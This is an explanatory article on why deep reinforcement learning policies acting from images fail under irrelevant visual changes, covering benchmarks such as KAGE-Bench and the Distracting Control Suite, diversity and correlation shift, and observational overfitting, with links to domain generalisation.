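# Why deep reinforcement learning policies fail under irrelevant visual changes, and the link to domain generalisation

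## Acting from images, and what makes a change irrelevant

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the agent's actions, and it can learn to do so from raw camera or screen images. Such networks often fail when the scene looks different but the task is the same, even if only the wall colour, lighting or backdrop has changed.

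Domain generalisation is a related problem in supervised learning, where a network learns from examples labelled with the correct answer. The network is trained on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, and must predict well on data from a source not used in training. Reinforcement learning researchers have borrowed terms and methods from this field, though how much these can help depends on how similar the two problems are.

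### A game known only through its pixels

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) presents a side-scrolling platform game built for experiments on visual change. The game has a short set of rules, and in it a character runs to the right and jumps over gaps in the ground.

At every step the game is in some latent state $s$: where the character is, how fast it is moving, what the ground ahead looks like. The state is "latent" because the agent has no direct access to it. The observation function $O$, also called the renderer, turns the state into an image $o$. In this game the image has 128 by 128 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 49,152 numbers. The policy $\pi$ is the network that maps those numbers to a probability for each of eight actions, the possible combinations of left, right and jump. A transition rule $P$ then produces the next state from the current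 state and the action. One step of play is therefore

$$o_t \sim O(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where the sign $\sim$ means "drawn at random from", since chance may enter at each stage. The image appears in the first two expressions and not in the third. It can influence what happens next only by way of the action.

Each step also yields a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$, a single number. Here the character earns points for ground it covers for the first time, and it loses points for jumping, for standing still and for the mere passing of time. The return is the sum of these rewards over an episode, usually with a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37 of a point today. Training adjusts the network to raise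 the expected return,

$$J(\pi; O) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The $O$ in $J(\pi; O)$ is there because the same network can earn different returns under different renderers.

### Changing the picture and nothing else

Suppose the agent has trained with a black background and we change the background to purple. The gaps are in the same places, a jump carries the character as far as before, and progress earns the same points. This is a visual shift, in which $P$ and $r$ stay fixed and only $O$ changes. Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and also assume that the best action in each latent state is the same under both renderers. That assumption holds for the purple background, yet the standard policy that Cherepanov and colleagues trained on black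 lost 92.2% of its success rate on purple.

*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) illustrates irrelevance with a robot that has to wash dishes in a kitchen where somebody changes the wallpaper. Two views of the kitchen count as equivalent if every action earns the same expected reward in both and leads to equivalent situations with the same probabilities. By that test, the wallpaper is irrelevant but the dirt on a plate is not. Even a background that fills most of the image can be irrelevant.

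Many changes outside the laboratory affect more than the image. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts the variation a self-driving car faces by the part of the problem it changes. Weather and time of day alter the observation function, a different road surface alters the dynamics, and a different destination alters the reward. Snow alters both the observations and the dynamics, since it whitens the image and lengthens the braking distance. A car that crashes in snow may have misread the scene, or it may have read the scene correctly and braked as if on a dry road. Isolating the first error requires a change that affects only the image.

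The usual measure of the damage is the generalisation gap,

$$\Delta(\pi) = J(\pi; O_{\text{train}}) - J(\pi; O_{\text{test}}).$$

The test is zero-shot, meaning the policy gets no data or further training from the test environment. Zelezetsky and colleagues measure the gap as the absolute difference between training and test performance, so a policy that does better at test also has a gap. A signed difference also shows whether performance rose or fell.

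A small gap alone is weak evidence of a good policy. As Kirk and colleagues point out for supervised learning, a model that performs at chance in both training and testing has a gap of zero. In the platform game, a policy that holds down right and jump at every step cannot have a visual gap, because it ignores the image. Cherepanov and colleagues found that this policy finishes the course 59% of the time, but the constant jumping lowers its return to about −5,000, while trained policies averaged between roughly −120 and −290 under their training renderers. Return can also overstate success, since an agent that covers most of the course but never completes it still collects most of the reward for progress. It is therefore worth reporting test performance alongside the gap and, in a game like this one, success rate alongside return.

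### The supervised version

In supervised learning, the data are pairs of an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a label $y$, such as "dog". A predictor $f$ maps inputs to labels, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ measures how wrong a prediction is. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines a domain as data drawn from one joint distribution of inputs and labels. Domain generalisation uses training domains with different distributions $P^1, \dots, P^M$ to find the predictor with the lowest expected loss on a further distribution $P^{\text{test}}$, which is not used in training. The paper's example is PACS, a collection of pictures in four styles. A network might be trained to recognise objects in sketches, cartoons and paintings, then tested on photographs.

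In domain generalisation, the learner sees no data from the test domain in advance, not even the unlabelled inputs that domain adaptation allows. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, observe that a learner can succeed only if some statistical regularity holds across both training and test domains. Methods therefore have to assume such a regularity, and they differ in which one they assume. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), for instance, looks for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain.

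The default is to make no special bet. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools the examples from all training domains, $n$ in total, and minimises the average loss

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

without regard to which domain an example came from. It is ordinary training, and the yardstick for anything more elaborate.

The game has the same structure. There are training renderers $O_1, \dots, O_M$, for example one for each of several background colours, and an unseen renderer $O_{\text{test}}$. The goal is a high $J(\pi; O_{\text{test}})$. The counterpart of ERM is to maximise the average return over the training renderers, $\frac{1}{M}\sum_i J(\pi; O_i)$. The terms of the two problems correspond as follows.

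| Domain generalisation | Reinforcement learning under a visual shift |
|---|---|
| Domain | Observation function $O$ |
| Input image $x$ | Observed image $o$ |
| Content of the image that determines the label | Latent state $s$ |
| Correct label $y$ | Right action in state $s$ |
| Predictor $f$ | Policy $\pi$ |
| Accuracy | Return $J$ |
| ERM on pooled data | Maximising average return over the training renderers |
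| Loss of accuracy on the unseen domain | Generalisation gap |

The pairing is a working hypothesis, to be tested after the evidence from both fields has been presented. Some rows already look weaker than others. A classifier learns from the correct label for each picture, whereas the agent receives only points from the game and has to discover the right action. A mistimed jump also changes what the agent faces a second later, while a classifier's mistake doesn't affect the next picture.

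### New appearances and broken links

Visual shifts come in two forms that call for different remedies. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) introduced this distinction in supervised learning to make sense of the many datasets then used to test models outside their training distribution.

In a diversity shift, the test images contain appearances that never occurred in training. The standard example in image classification is PACS, where a network trained only on sketches, cartoons and paintings is tested on photographs, whose texture was absent from the training images. In the game, the change from black to purple is a diversity shift.

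In a correlation shift, every appearance is familiar, but its relation to the right answer changes. The image-classification example is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits tinted red or green. Colour is strongly correlated with the label in training, and the correlation reverses at test. In the platform game, suppose wide gaps always come with a red sky in training and narrow gaps with a blue one. A policy could then choose its jump length from the sky alone. If the colours are swapped at test, a policy that does this will jump short at wide gaps, although it has seen both skies thousands of times.

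Ye and colleagues turned the distinction into two numbers. They consider the features $z$ of an image that do not determine the label, and write $p$ for probabilities in training and $q$ for probabilities at test. The set $\mathcal{S}$ holds the features that occur in only one of the two, and $\mathcal{T}$ holds those that occur in both. Then

$$D_{\text{div}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{S}} |p(z) - q(z)|\,dz, \qquad D_{\text{cor}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\int_{\mathcal{T}} \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_{y} |p(y \mid z) - q(y \mid z)|\,dz.$$

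$D_{\text{div}}$ measures the probability of features that training and test don't share. $D_{\text{cor}}$ measures how much the labels that go with shared features change, and its square root limits the weight of rare features. Both range from 0 to 1. If the background is always black in training and always purple at test, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 1 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0. With the swapped skies, $D_{\text{div}}$ is 0 and $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 1, if both colours are equally common and the correct jump is treated as the label.

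The same dataset can exhibit either shift. When Ye and colleagues changed the correlation between colour and digit in Colored MNIST from 0.1 in training to 0.9 at test, they estimated a correlation shift of 0.67 and a diversity shift of zero. When they left the correlation alone and coloured the test digits blue, they estimated a correlation shift of zero and a diversity shift of 0.93. Real datasets may contain both. The taxonomy is still used, for instance in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift, an older notion in which the inputs change but the distribution of labels for a given input does not.

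Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, produced both shifts in a single control task, in which the agent moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. The pole came in two lengths, and each needed its own way of moving the cart. In training, one length was blue with probability 0.95 and green otherwise, and the other had the opposite odds. At test the odds were reversed. This is still a visual shift in the strict sense, because pole length belongs to the latent state and only the probability of each colour for a given length has changed. With pole length in place of the label, $D_{\text{cor}}$ is 0.9. They also tested 216 colours the agent had never seen. A policy trained with SVEA, an algorithm that already alters its training images to make policies more robust, earned an average return of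 589 in its best new colour and 166 in its worst.

These correlations can arise unintentionally. In *Seeing is not Believing* (2023), a robot arm learns to lift a block, and the green block always starts on the left side of the table. Dunion and colleagues note that the agent itself is also a source. As it improves, it spends more time near the goal, so its position and the goal's position become correlated in the data it collects.

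Training the agent on more colours is an obvious way to address a diversity shift. It helps less with a correlation shift, because the agent has already seen the colours in training and instead needs data that break the link between colour and action.

### Why an indifferent policy can exist

A policy can play equally well on black and on purple because both images still contain the latent state. *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) states the condition for a single environment, which is that each observation can come from only one latent state. A perfect decoding function $f^*$ then exists that maps any image back to its latent state. Zhang and colleagues extended the condition to a family of environments with different renderers, which they call a block MDP. In a block MDP, the same image can't represent different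 states under different renderers.

Let $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ be the best policy for an agent that could read the latent state directly. It depends only on $P$ and $r$, so changing the renderer does not change it. The image policy $\pi(a \mid o) = \pi^*(a \mid f^*(o))$ decodes the state from the image and then acts on it. This policy acts as $\pi^*$ would in every state and under every renderer in the family, so it achieves the highest possible return under each of them and its gap is zero.

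The argument fails when an image no longer identifies the state. If the camera tilts upwards and the lower edge of the frame cuts off the ground, a gap and solid floor produce the same image. A policy that jumps with probability $p$ when it sees this image will run into the gap with probability $1 - p$ if there is one, and jump needlessly with probability $p$ if the floor is solid, so training cannot bring both errors to zero. The problem has become partially observable. Zhang and colleagues observe that learning the value of an image may then be ill-posed, because one image can correspond to states with different values. Memory can help if the gap was visible a few frames earlier, but a policy that acts only on the current frame has no memory.

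Gentler changes can do the same damage. Removing all colour makes lava indistinguishable from rock if they differ only in colour, though it is harmless in a game where shapes convey everything the agent needs. Cherepanov and colleagues include tests with decoys that have the character's exact shape and colour, so a single frame may not show which figure the agent controls. In all these cases $P$ and $r$ are unchanged, so the formal definition of a visual shift still applies, but part of the measured gap is a loss that no policy acting on the same visual input could have avoided. A change is therefore irrelevant only if it keeps the dynamics and rewards fixed and the image still reveals whatever the right action depends on.

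Even when a decoder exists, training may not find it. For example, a renderer could shuffle the pixels of every frame in a fixed pattern unknown to the agent. All the information would survive, but an agent trained on ordinary frames would have no way to read it. Zhang and colleagues concede that the problem can be made arbitrarily hard if the renderers produce sets of images with nothing in common, and *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) adds that without shared structure between renderers, generalisation to a new one can be impossible. Both works therefore concentrate on renderers that overlap in an orderly way, for example by placing the same rendering of the state next to varying noise. The purple background comes close to this favourable case because, although no purple frame matches a black one as a whole, the character and the ground are drawn exactly as they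 were in training.

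## Which visual changes break a policy, and by how much

How much a policy's performance drops depends on what changed between training and test. The first widely used benchmarks changed many things at once, so although they made it easy to show that policies fail, it was hard to explain why.

### Benchmarks that change several things together

CoinRun is a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The character starts at the far left, and its only reward is a coin at the far right. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and tested them on new levels. After 256 million training steps, a small convolutional network (the standard type for images) trained on 100 levels solved 99% of those levels and 67% of new ones. With 16,000 training levels, the figures were 89% and 88%.

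New CoinRun levels differ from the training levels in the number, length and height of their sections and in how often obstacles appear. A policy that dies on a new level may have misclassified a familiar obstacle or met an arrangement it had never learned to handle.

Procgen, introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), extended the idea to 16 games. A program chooses each level's layout and artwork, and where and when things appear. Researchers usually train on the first 200 levels of a game and test on its full range of levels, as *Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does. The artwork and the layout therefore change together between training and testing.

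Suppose $J(\ell, v)$ is a policy's return on layouts $\ell$ drawn with appearance $v$, with subscript 0 for training and 1 for test. The generalisation gap is then the sum of two losses:

$$J(\ell_0, v_0) - J(\ell_1, v_1) = \underbrace{\big[J(\ell_0, v_0) - J(\ell_1, v_0)\big]}_{\text{new layout}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\ell_1, v_0) - J(\ell_1, v_1)\big]}_{\text{new appearance}}.$$

A test on held-out levels measures only the total performance loss from new layouts and new visual styles. Separating the two losses requires a third measurement, on new layouts drawn in the old style, which the usual protocol doesn't include.

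Two later benchmarks kept the task fixed, and both build on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated physics tasks such as making a two-legged figure walk. In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, Hansen and Wang (2020) trained agents in one unchanging scene for the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, then tested them in scenes with random colours and in scenes with a video playing in the background.

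In *The Distracting Control Suite*, Stone, Ramirez and colleagues (2021) varied object colours, the background and the camera's pose, each at a strength from 0 to 1. In one experiment, they trained agents on the plain scenes and then raised the strength at test. The best agents lost half their score at a strength of 0.6 for colour, 0.2 for the camera and less than 0.1 for the background. At a strength of 0.1, the background is still 90% original and only 10% video. It hardly mattered whether the distraction moved during an episode or stayed still.

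These strengths don't share a common unit, so a colour strength of 0.6 is not three times as large a change as a camera strength of 0.2. The colour strength lets each colour channel shift by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. The camera strength lets the viewing angle change by up to 18 degrees and the distance vary between 0.9 and 1.3 times the original. The background result is easier to interpret because such a faint change did so much damage.

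Stone and colleagues also found that combined distractions harm performance more than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Suppose new colours alone leave an agent with 80% of its score, and so does a new background alone. If the two effects were independent, the agent would keep 64% of its score under both. Because combinations do worse than this, a loss under several simultaneous visual changes can't simply be divided into a share for each, even when the task is fixed.

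*RL-ViGen* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a broader benchmark with five types of task: locomotion, table-top manipulation, manipulation with a robotic hand, indoor navigation and driving. It varies appearance, lighting, camera view, scene structure and the robot's body. The last two are not purely visual changes, since they can also alter the dynamics or the meaning of an action. In one driving test, policies trained on highways were tested on narrow roads, tunnels and roundabouts in heavy rain at sunset. Every algorithm did poorly, but here too the cause could be perception or driving skill.

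### One change at a time

Cherepanov and colleagues designed KAGE-Bench, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, to solve this attribution problem. It consists of 34 pairs of settings for the platform game described earlier. The two settings in a pair differ in one visual parameter, such as the background or the brightness, while the physics, rewards and all other visual parameters stay the same. Any systematic difference in score must therefore come from the policy's reaction to the changed image, as Cherepanov and colleagues also prove formally.

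The tested agent learns by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. Its convolutional network takes a single frame as input and has no memory of earlier ones. For each pair, Cherepanov and colleagues trained 10 agents from different random seeds for 25 million steps each. At regular intervals, they scored the current policy over 128 episodes in the training setting and 128 in the test setting. They took each run's best value on each measure, averaged these values over the 10 runs, and then averaged the results over the pairs in each group.

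The pairs fall into six groups. Filters alter the whole image, for example by changing its hue or contrast. Lighting effects add point lights to the scene. Layout colour is the colour of the ground and platforms. Distractors are extra figures or shapes that play no part in the game. The other two groups change the background and the character's appearance.

| What changes | Pairs | Success in training | Success at test | Fall in success | Fall in distance | Return in training | Return at test |
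|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | 9 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 86.8% | 11.7% | −205 | −652 |
| Lighting effects | 3 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 80.5% | 20.8% | −224 | −725 |
| Layout colour | 1 | 0.86 | 0.32 | 62.8% | 4.0% | −119 | −280 |
| Background | 10 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 53.3% | 30.5% | −118 | −936 |
| Distractors | 6 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 30.9% | 4.0% | −178 | −307 |
| Agent appearance | 5 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 21.1% | 2.4% | −293 | −409 |

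The falls in success and distance are percentages of the training value.

The background average conceals two very different outcomes, as a few of its pairs show.

| Training background | Test background | Success in training | Success at test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White noise | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Black | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Red, green or blue | Purple, lime or indigo | 0.80 | 0.65 |
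| One image | Another image | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Three images | Another image | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Test success averages about 0.03 in the five pairs where the agent trained on black and about 0.83 in the other five, so the group's average of 0.42 is typical of neither half. The second and third rows share the same test colours, so the difference between them comes from training. A policy trained on three background colours performed fairly well on three new ones, while a policy trained only on black almost never finished.

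Surprisingly, training on one background image works much better than training on one colour. A possible reason is that the game scrolls the image as the character advances, so many different patches appear behind the same character and ground, whereas a black background looks the same throughout. Cherepanov and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The distractor pairs vary just as widely. Adding other characters of 27 different designs to the level left success at 0.80. For an agent drawn as a skeleton, adding skeletons that followed the camera, and so stayed in view, cut success from 0.70 to 0.48. Adding seven moving shapes identical to the agent cut success from 0.75 to 0.06. As noted earlier, part of the loss from such look-alikes may be unavoidable.

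The images used in training, and whether the new material resembles something the network relies on, seem to matter at least as much as how much of the image changes. Area may partly explain the ranking, since filters affect the whole frame and the character's box of 16 by 24 pixels covers only about 2% of it, but it doesn't explain the individual comparisons well. Replacing one background image with another changes much of the frame and reduces success only a little, whereas adding seven small shapes leaves most of the frame unchanged and nearly eliminates success.

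### Why distance and return can hide failure

Under the filters, distance fell by 11.7% and success by 86.8%. The difference is largely due to how the game defines success. An episode lasts 500 steps, the character moves about one unit per step, and success requires 490 units. A run therefore fails if it wastes more than about ten steps.

Average distance alone can hide a policy's failure to finish. When all colour was removed from the image, average distance fell by only 13%, from 499 to 436 units, but the policy almost never finished, and success fell from 1.00 to 0.02. With strong random colour jitter, average distance rose by 3% while success fell by 91%.

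The noise background largely stopped the policy from working. Distance fell from 456 to 124 units, so the character made no progress for most of the episode. Removing colour had only made the policy less precise, even though the success rates were nearly identical, at 0.02 without colour and 0.01 on noise.

Return has a different weakness, which is that it depends mostly on how sparingly the character jumps and how rarely it gets stuck. In the game's default settings, each new unit of distance adds 0.2 points, each step with the jump button pressed subtracts 10, each step without horizontal movement subtracts 5, and every step subtracts a further 0.1. Finishing earns no bonus. A complete run earns about 100 points for progress, which ten steps of jumping would cancel.

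In the filter results, average return fell by about 448 points, but the 51 units of lost distance account for only about 10 of those points. Nearly all the rest must come from extra jumps and from standing still.

Visual changes that reduce return by similar amounts can also have very different effects on the success rate. Redrawing the agent as a teal line instead of a teal circle reduced return by 190 points and the success rate by 30%, while adding heavy pixel noise reduced return by 210 points and the success rate by 86%.

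### Comparison with a policy that ignores the image

A blind rule that always moves right and jumps succeeded 59% of the time. The trained policy's test success rate was lower than that in 25 of the 34 pairs. It was 11% under the filters and 16% under the lighting effects.

A moderate success rate at test is therefore weak evidence that a policy still responds to the scene. The distractor group's success rate of 0.56 could come from a policy that had stopped responding to the ground and always jumped, but its return of −307 rules this out, because the blind rule's return is −5,000.

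Measured by success alone, using the altered image was often worse than ignoring it. A policy that merely lost information could in principle fall back on a fixed habit that works reasonably well, such as constant jumping, but the trained policies had no such fallback. They had learned to jump sparingly, and when they jumped at the wrong moments, the character got stuck at obstacles that constant jumping would often have cleared.

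The trained policies still had much higher returns, however. Even with the noise background, which lowered their return the most, they scored −1,979, while a policy that chose its actions at random scored −3,892 and never finished. The blind rule succeeds more often because it ignores how much jumping lowers return, so it is useful as a check on the success figures but is hardly a better way to play.

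### How far the KAGE-Bench figures reach

The ranking of the six groups depends on which changes Cherepanov and colleagues included. They tried many visual parameters on the same kind of PPO agent, then selected pairs that covered a range from mild to severe failure. A different selection would give different averages, and they warn against treating the order as universal. The layout group has only one pair.

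Some of the filters are extreme, and much stronger than changing a character from teal to pink. The contrast test multiplies each colour value's distance from mid-grey by 128, which forces practically every colour channel fully on or fully off. The vignette test, which darkens the edges of the frame, uses a strength of 10, although the configuration file gives an expected range of roughly 0 to 1. The table therefore doesn't show that filters are more harmful than a new character design at comparable strength, and it is not obvious what comparable strength would mean.

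Chance in training adds further uncertainty. All nine filter pairs have the same training setting, "no filters", yet their average training success ranges from 0.60 to 1.00. Several results look as if most runs learned the game and a few never did. For instance, the black-to-noise pair has a training success of 0.90 with a standard error of 0.10, exactly what nine perfect runs and one complete failure would produce. Small differences are therefore hard to interpret. The difference between a 21% fall for agent appearance and a 31% fall for distractors might disappear in another set of runs, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.01 is much too large to be explained by a few failed runs.

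Reporting the best checkpoint makes the scores optimistic. The highest training success and the highest test success may come from different checkpoints in the same run, and someone deploying a policy could not use test results to choose one. This strengthens the finding of severe failures, since even the most favourable checkpoint did badly. The finding that other failures were mild is less certain, because the policy trained on three images may have handled a new image well at one point and worse later.

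The game is simple and its visual changes are stylised, so the percentages should not be applied to robots or cars. However, work on other tasks supports the finding that changes to backgrounds and lighting can be very damaging. *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of visual change separately on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. One of the agents tested, TD-MPC2, learns a model of its environment and uses it to plan. It did well in the plain scenes, but its normalised score dropped to about 0.32 with strongly altered background colours, 0.32 with strongly coloured light and 0.05 with the harder video backgrounds.

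### Camera and viewpoint

KAGE-Bench does not move or turn the camera between training and test. Turning the camera is also a visual shift, but unlike recolouring, it moves objects across the image and alters their apparent shapes and distances. A policy that has learned to jump when a gap is a certain number of pixels away will then jump at the wrong time, even if it recognises the gap perfectly.

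Yuan and colleagues tested algorithms with new camera views on tasks in which a simulated robotic hand handles objects. They found that most algorithms kept some of their ability after small changes, and attribute this to a common training technique that shifts each image by a few pixels. Nearly all the algorithms failed after large changes in the camera's position, orientation and field of view.

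The exception was SGQN, an algorithm that trains its network to rely on the pixels that matter most for its decisions. SGQN had done badly in the indoor navigation and driving tests, which changed colours, lighting or weather. An algorithm's rank under one kind of visual change is therefore a poor guide to its rank under another. This comparison is imperfect because the tasks also differed. The navigation and driving agents had a first-person view that did not show their own bodies, while the hand was visible to the camera.

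Park and colleagues compared different camera changes on the same set of tasks. Their own method, VIGOR, held up well when they moved the camera's focus slightly without turning the camera. They then rotated the camera by up to 27 degrees in an easier version and up to 72 degrees in a harder one. The performance of every method they tested, including VIGOR, dropped sharply, and none could control the tasks reliably.

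Some of this loss would affect any policy, because the visual change hides what the policy needs to see. In the task of swinging up and balancing a pole on a cart, certain rotations moved the cart and pole out of the picture. But that doesn't explain the effect of the smaller changes in the Distracting Control Suite, where camera angles within 18 degrees of the original and modest changes in distance were enough to halve the scores of the best agents.

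## How training makes a policy depend on irrelevant features

A policy is rewarded for its actions, regardless of which parts of the image it used to choose them. If an irrelevant feature predicts the right action throughout training, a policy that uses it can score as well as one that uses the relevant features. Song, Jiang and colleagues named this reliance "observational overfitting" and studied it in a commercial video game and in control problems simple enough to solve analytically (*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, 2019).

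### The timer in Sonic

Song and colleagues trained agents to play the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, with reward for moving the character to the right. The agents trained on 47 levels until they reached a reward of 5,000, and the researchers then tested them on 11 new levels. They also made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures.

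The timer is informative even though it shows nothing about the terrain. The game is predictable enough that pressing the same buttons at the same moments takes the character to the same place, so a policy can learn what to press at each timer reading. Song and colleagues confirmed that this is possible by training an agent that saw only the scoreboard, which includes the timer, and that agent also reached 5,000. The background is informative because it scrolls backwards as the character moves forwards, which shows how far the character has come.

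They then covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training. The average reward on new levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for a small convolutional network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 for IMPALA, a network with extra shortcut connections between layers. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so both gains are probably real.

However, the gain was only about a tenth, and the scores stayed far below the 5,000 reached in training. The test and training scores are not strictly comparable, because the test episodes started from various points in the new levels. Even so, the timer seems to explain only a small part of the loss. The new levels also had new layouts, and the agents could still see the clouds.

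### How credit reaches the background

The learning rule helps explain why a policy would pick up such features at all. Consider a simple policy that computes a score for each action as a weighted sum of image features $x$ and then turns the scores into probabilities. After the agent takes action $a$, a basic policy-gradient method changes the weights for that action by

$$\Delta\theta_a = \eta\, A\,\big(1 - \pi(a \mid o)\big)\, x,$$

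where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$, the advantage, measures how much better the outcome was than expected. PPO follows essentially the same gradient.

Each weight changes in proportion to the value of its feature at that moment, whether or not that feature is relevant. If a jump over a gap goes well while a cloud is overhead, the weights from both the gap and the cloud to jumping go up. The cloud's weight goes down again only if the agent also jumps under a cloud when it should not, which may never happen in the training levels.

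A deep network also learns the features themselves, which makes the process harder to follow. But the same signal trains those features, so the same limitation applies.

### A controller with too many solutions

To study this precisely, Song and colleagues write each observation as

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

Here $f(s)$ is the part of the image that represents the latent state in the same way in every level, such as the character and its enemies. The part $g_\theta(s)$, such as the scrolling background, also depends on the state, but in a way specific to level $\theta$. The function $h$ combines the two parts into one observation. Because $g_\theta(s)$ depends on the state, a policy can use it to choose the right action within that level, which it could not do with random noise.

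They first applied this model to the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, and the cost is quadratic. A very small version shows what goes wrong. Let the state be a single number $s$, which the action $a$ should bring to zero in one step. The cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s+a)^2$, so the right action is $-s$. The agent observes the pair $(s, c\cdot s)$, where $c$ is fixed within a level but differs between levels, and its policy is

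$$a = w_1 s + w_2\, c\, s.$$

If the only training level has $c = 1$, the cost is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + w_1 + w_2)^2 s^2$. Any two weights that sum to $-1$ make this cost zero, so infinitely many policies are perfect on the training level. These policies behave very differently in a level with $c = -1$.

| Weights $(w_1, w_2)$ | Action at $c = 1$ | Action at $c = -1$ | Cost at $c = -1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
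| $(-1, 0)$ | $-s$ | $-s$ | $0$ |
| $(-0.5, -0.5)$ | $-s$ | $0$ | $0.5\,s^2$ |
| $(0, -1)$ | $-s$ | $+s$ | $2\,s^2$ |

Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the policy in the middle row. At $c = 1$ the cost has the same slope in both weights, so they fall at the same rate until each reaches $-0.5$. In the new level their contributions cancel, and the policy does nothing. This policy has the smallest sum of squared weights of all the perfect policies. A preference for small weights often helps a model generalise, but here it spreads the action over both features.

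Random starting weights can make the problem worse. Training at $c = 1$ changes the sum of the weights but not their difference, so gradient descent starting from $(0.4, -0.2)$ ends at $(-0.2, -0.8)$. This policy is perfect in training, but at $c = -1$ it chooses $+0.6s$ and pushes the state further from zero.

Training on both levels gives two constraints: $w_1 + w_2 = -1$ from the level with $c = 1$, and $w_1 - w_2 = -1$ from the level with $c = -1$. Only $(-1, 0)$ satisfies both, so the second weight must be zero. Invariant risk minimisation also relies on differences between training environments to expose unstable features.

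However, the training levels must differ enough from each other. Training on $c = 1$ and $c = 0.9$ also has $(-1, 0)$ as its only perfect solution, but gradient descent quickly reaches about $(-0.52, -0.50)$, and the remaining error then shrinks more than a thousand times more slowly than the first part did. The average training cost at this point is about $0.0003\,s^2$, so training looks finished, but a policy stopped here does almost nothing at $c = -1$.

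Song and colleagues show that the larger problem has the same structure. Let $P_\star$ be the best controller for an agent that sees the state directly. In a single training level, a policy is optimal if it computes any share $\alpha$ of that controller's action from the output of $f$ and the rest from the output of $g_\theta$, but only $\alpha = 1$ is optimal across all levels.

They also solved a one-step version exactly for $m$ training levels whose $g$ features point in unrelated directions. When gradient descent starts from zero, the invariant part of the learned policy produces a share $m/(m+1)$ of the action. That is half with one level, as in the small example, and ten elevenths with ten. The dependence on the $g$ features fades gradually as $m$ grows, because unrelated levels don't conflict as directly as $c = 1$ and $c = -1$ do. Each level adds another set of features that the policy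 can use to produce a small part of the action.

With $n$ state variables and $p$ level-specific features, the expected cost of this solution in a new level works out as

$$\frac{n}{2(m+1)^2}\Big(1 + \frac{nm}{p}\Big).$$

For $n = 10$ and $p = 1000$, the cost of doing nothing is 5, while the policy's cost is about 1.26 after training on one level and 0.05 after ten. These figures are for weights that all start at zero. If the weights instead start as random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, the expected cost after ten levels is still about 50, ten times the cost of doing nothing. This is because gradient descent doesn't change the weights in directions that the training levels don't use, and a new level may use those directions. The extra cost grows with the square of the standard deviation, so starting with smaller weights greatly reduces it.

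In the full problem with many steps, Song and colleagues found that the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific features. They proved no such law for deep networks that learn from rewards, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on the network being linear. If two features indicate the same actions throughout training, a policy earns the same reward whichever one it uses.

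### What the size and design of the network change

The training data don't determine a single solution, so the network's design can affect which one training finds. Song and colleagues first tested this in the linear problem by splitting the policy matrix into a product of several matrices, which adds layers without enlarging the set of policies the network can represent. Both the extra layers and wider layers reduced the generalisation gap.

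Next they used PPO to train policies on standard simulated control tasks with ten training levels. Each policy received 30 numbers from the invariant part and 100 from the level-specific part. Larger networks often generalised better, but the effect depended on the task and on the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers. Adding tanh layers helped in balancing a pole on a cart, and widening ReLU layers helped a simulated swimmer. In a running task, adding tanh layers made training itself worse.

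For convolutional networks, they turned the state into an artificial image with one half from $f$ and the other from $g_\theta$. NatureCNN generalised worst, IMPALA did better and a larger version of IMPALA did best, the same order as on CoinRun. They then showed the networks only the half from $g_\theta$, so that a policy could succeed only by memorising each level. On the linear-quadratic problem, NatureCNN memorised 30 levels but not 50, IMPALA memorised 2 but not 5, and the larger IMPALA could not memorise even 2. The largest network was the worst at memorising, which may be part of why it generalised best.

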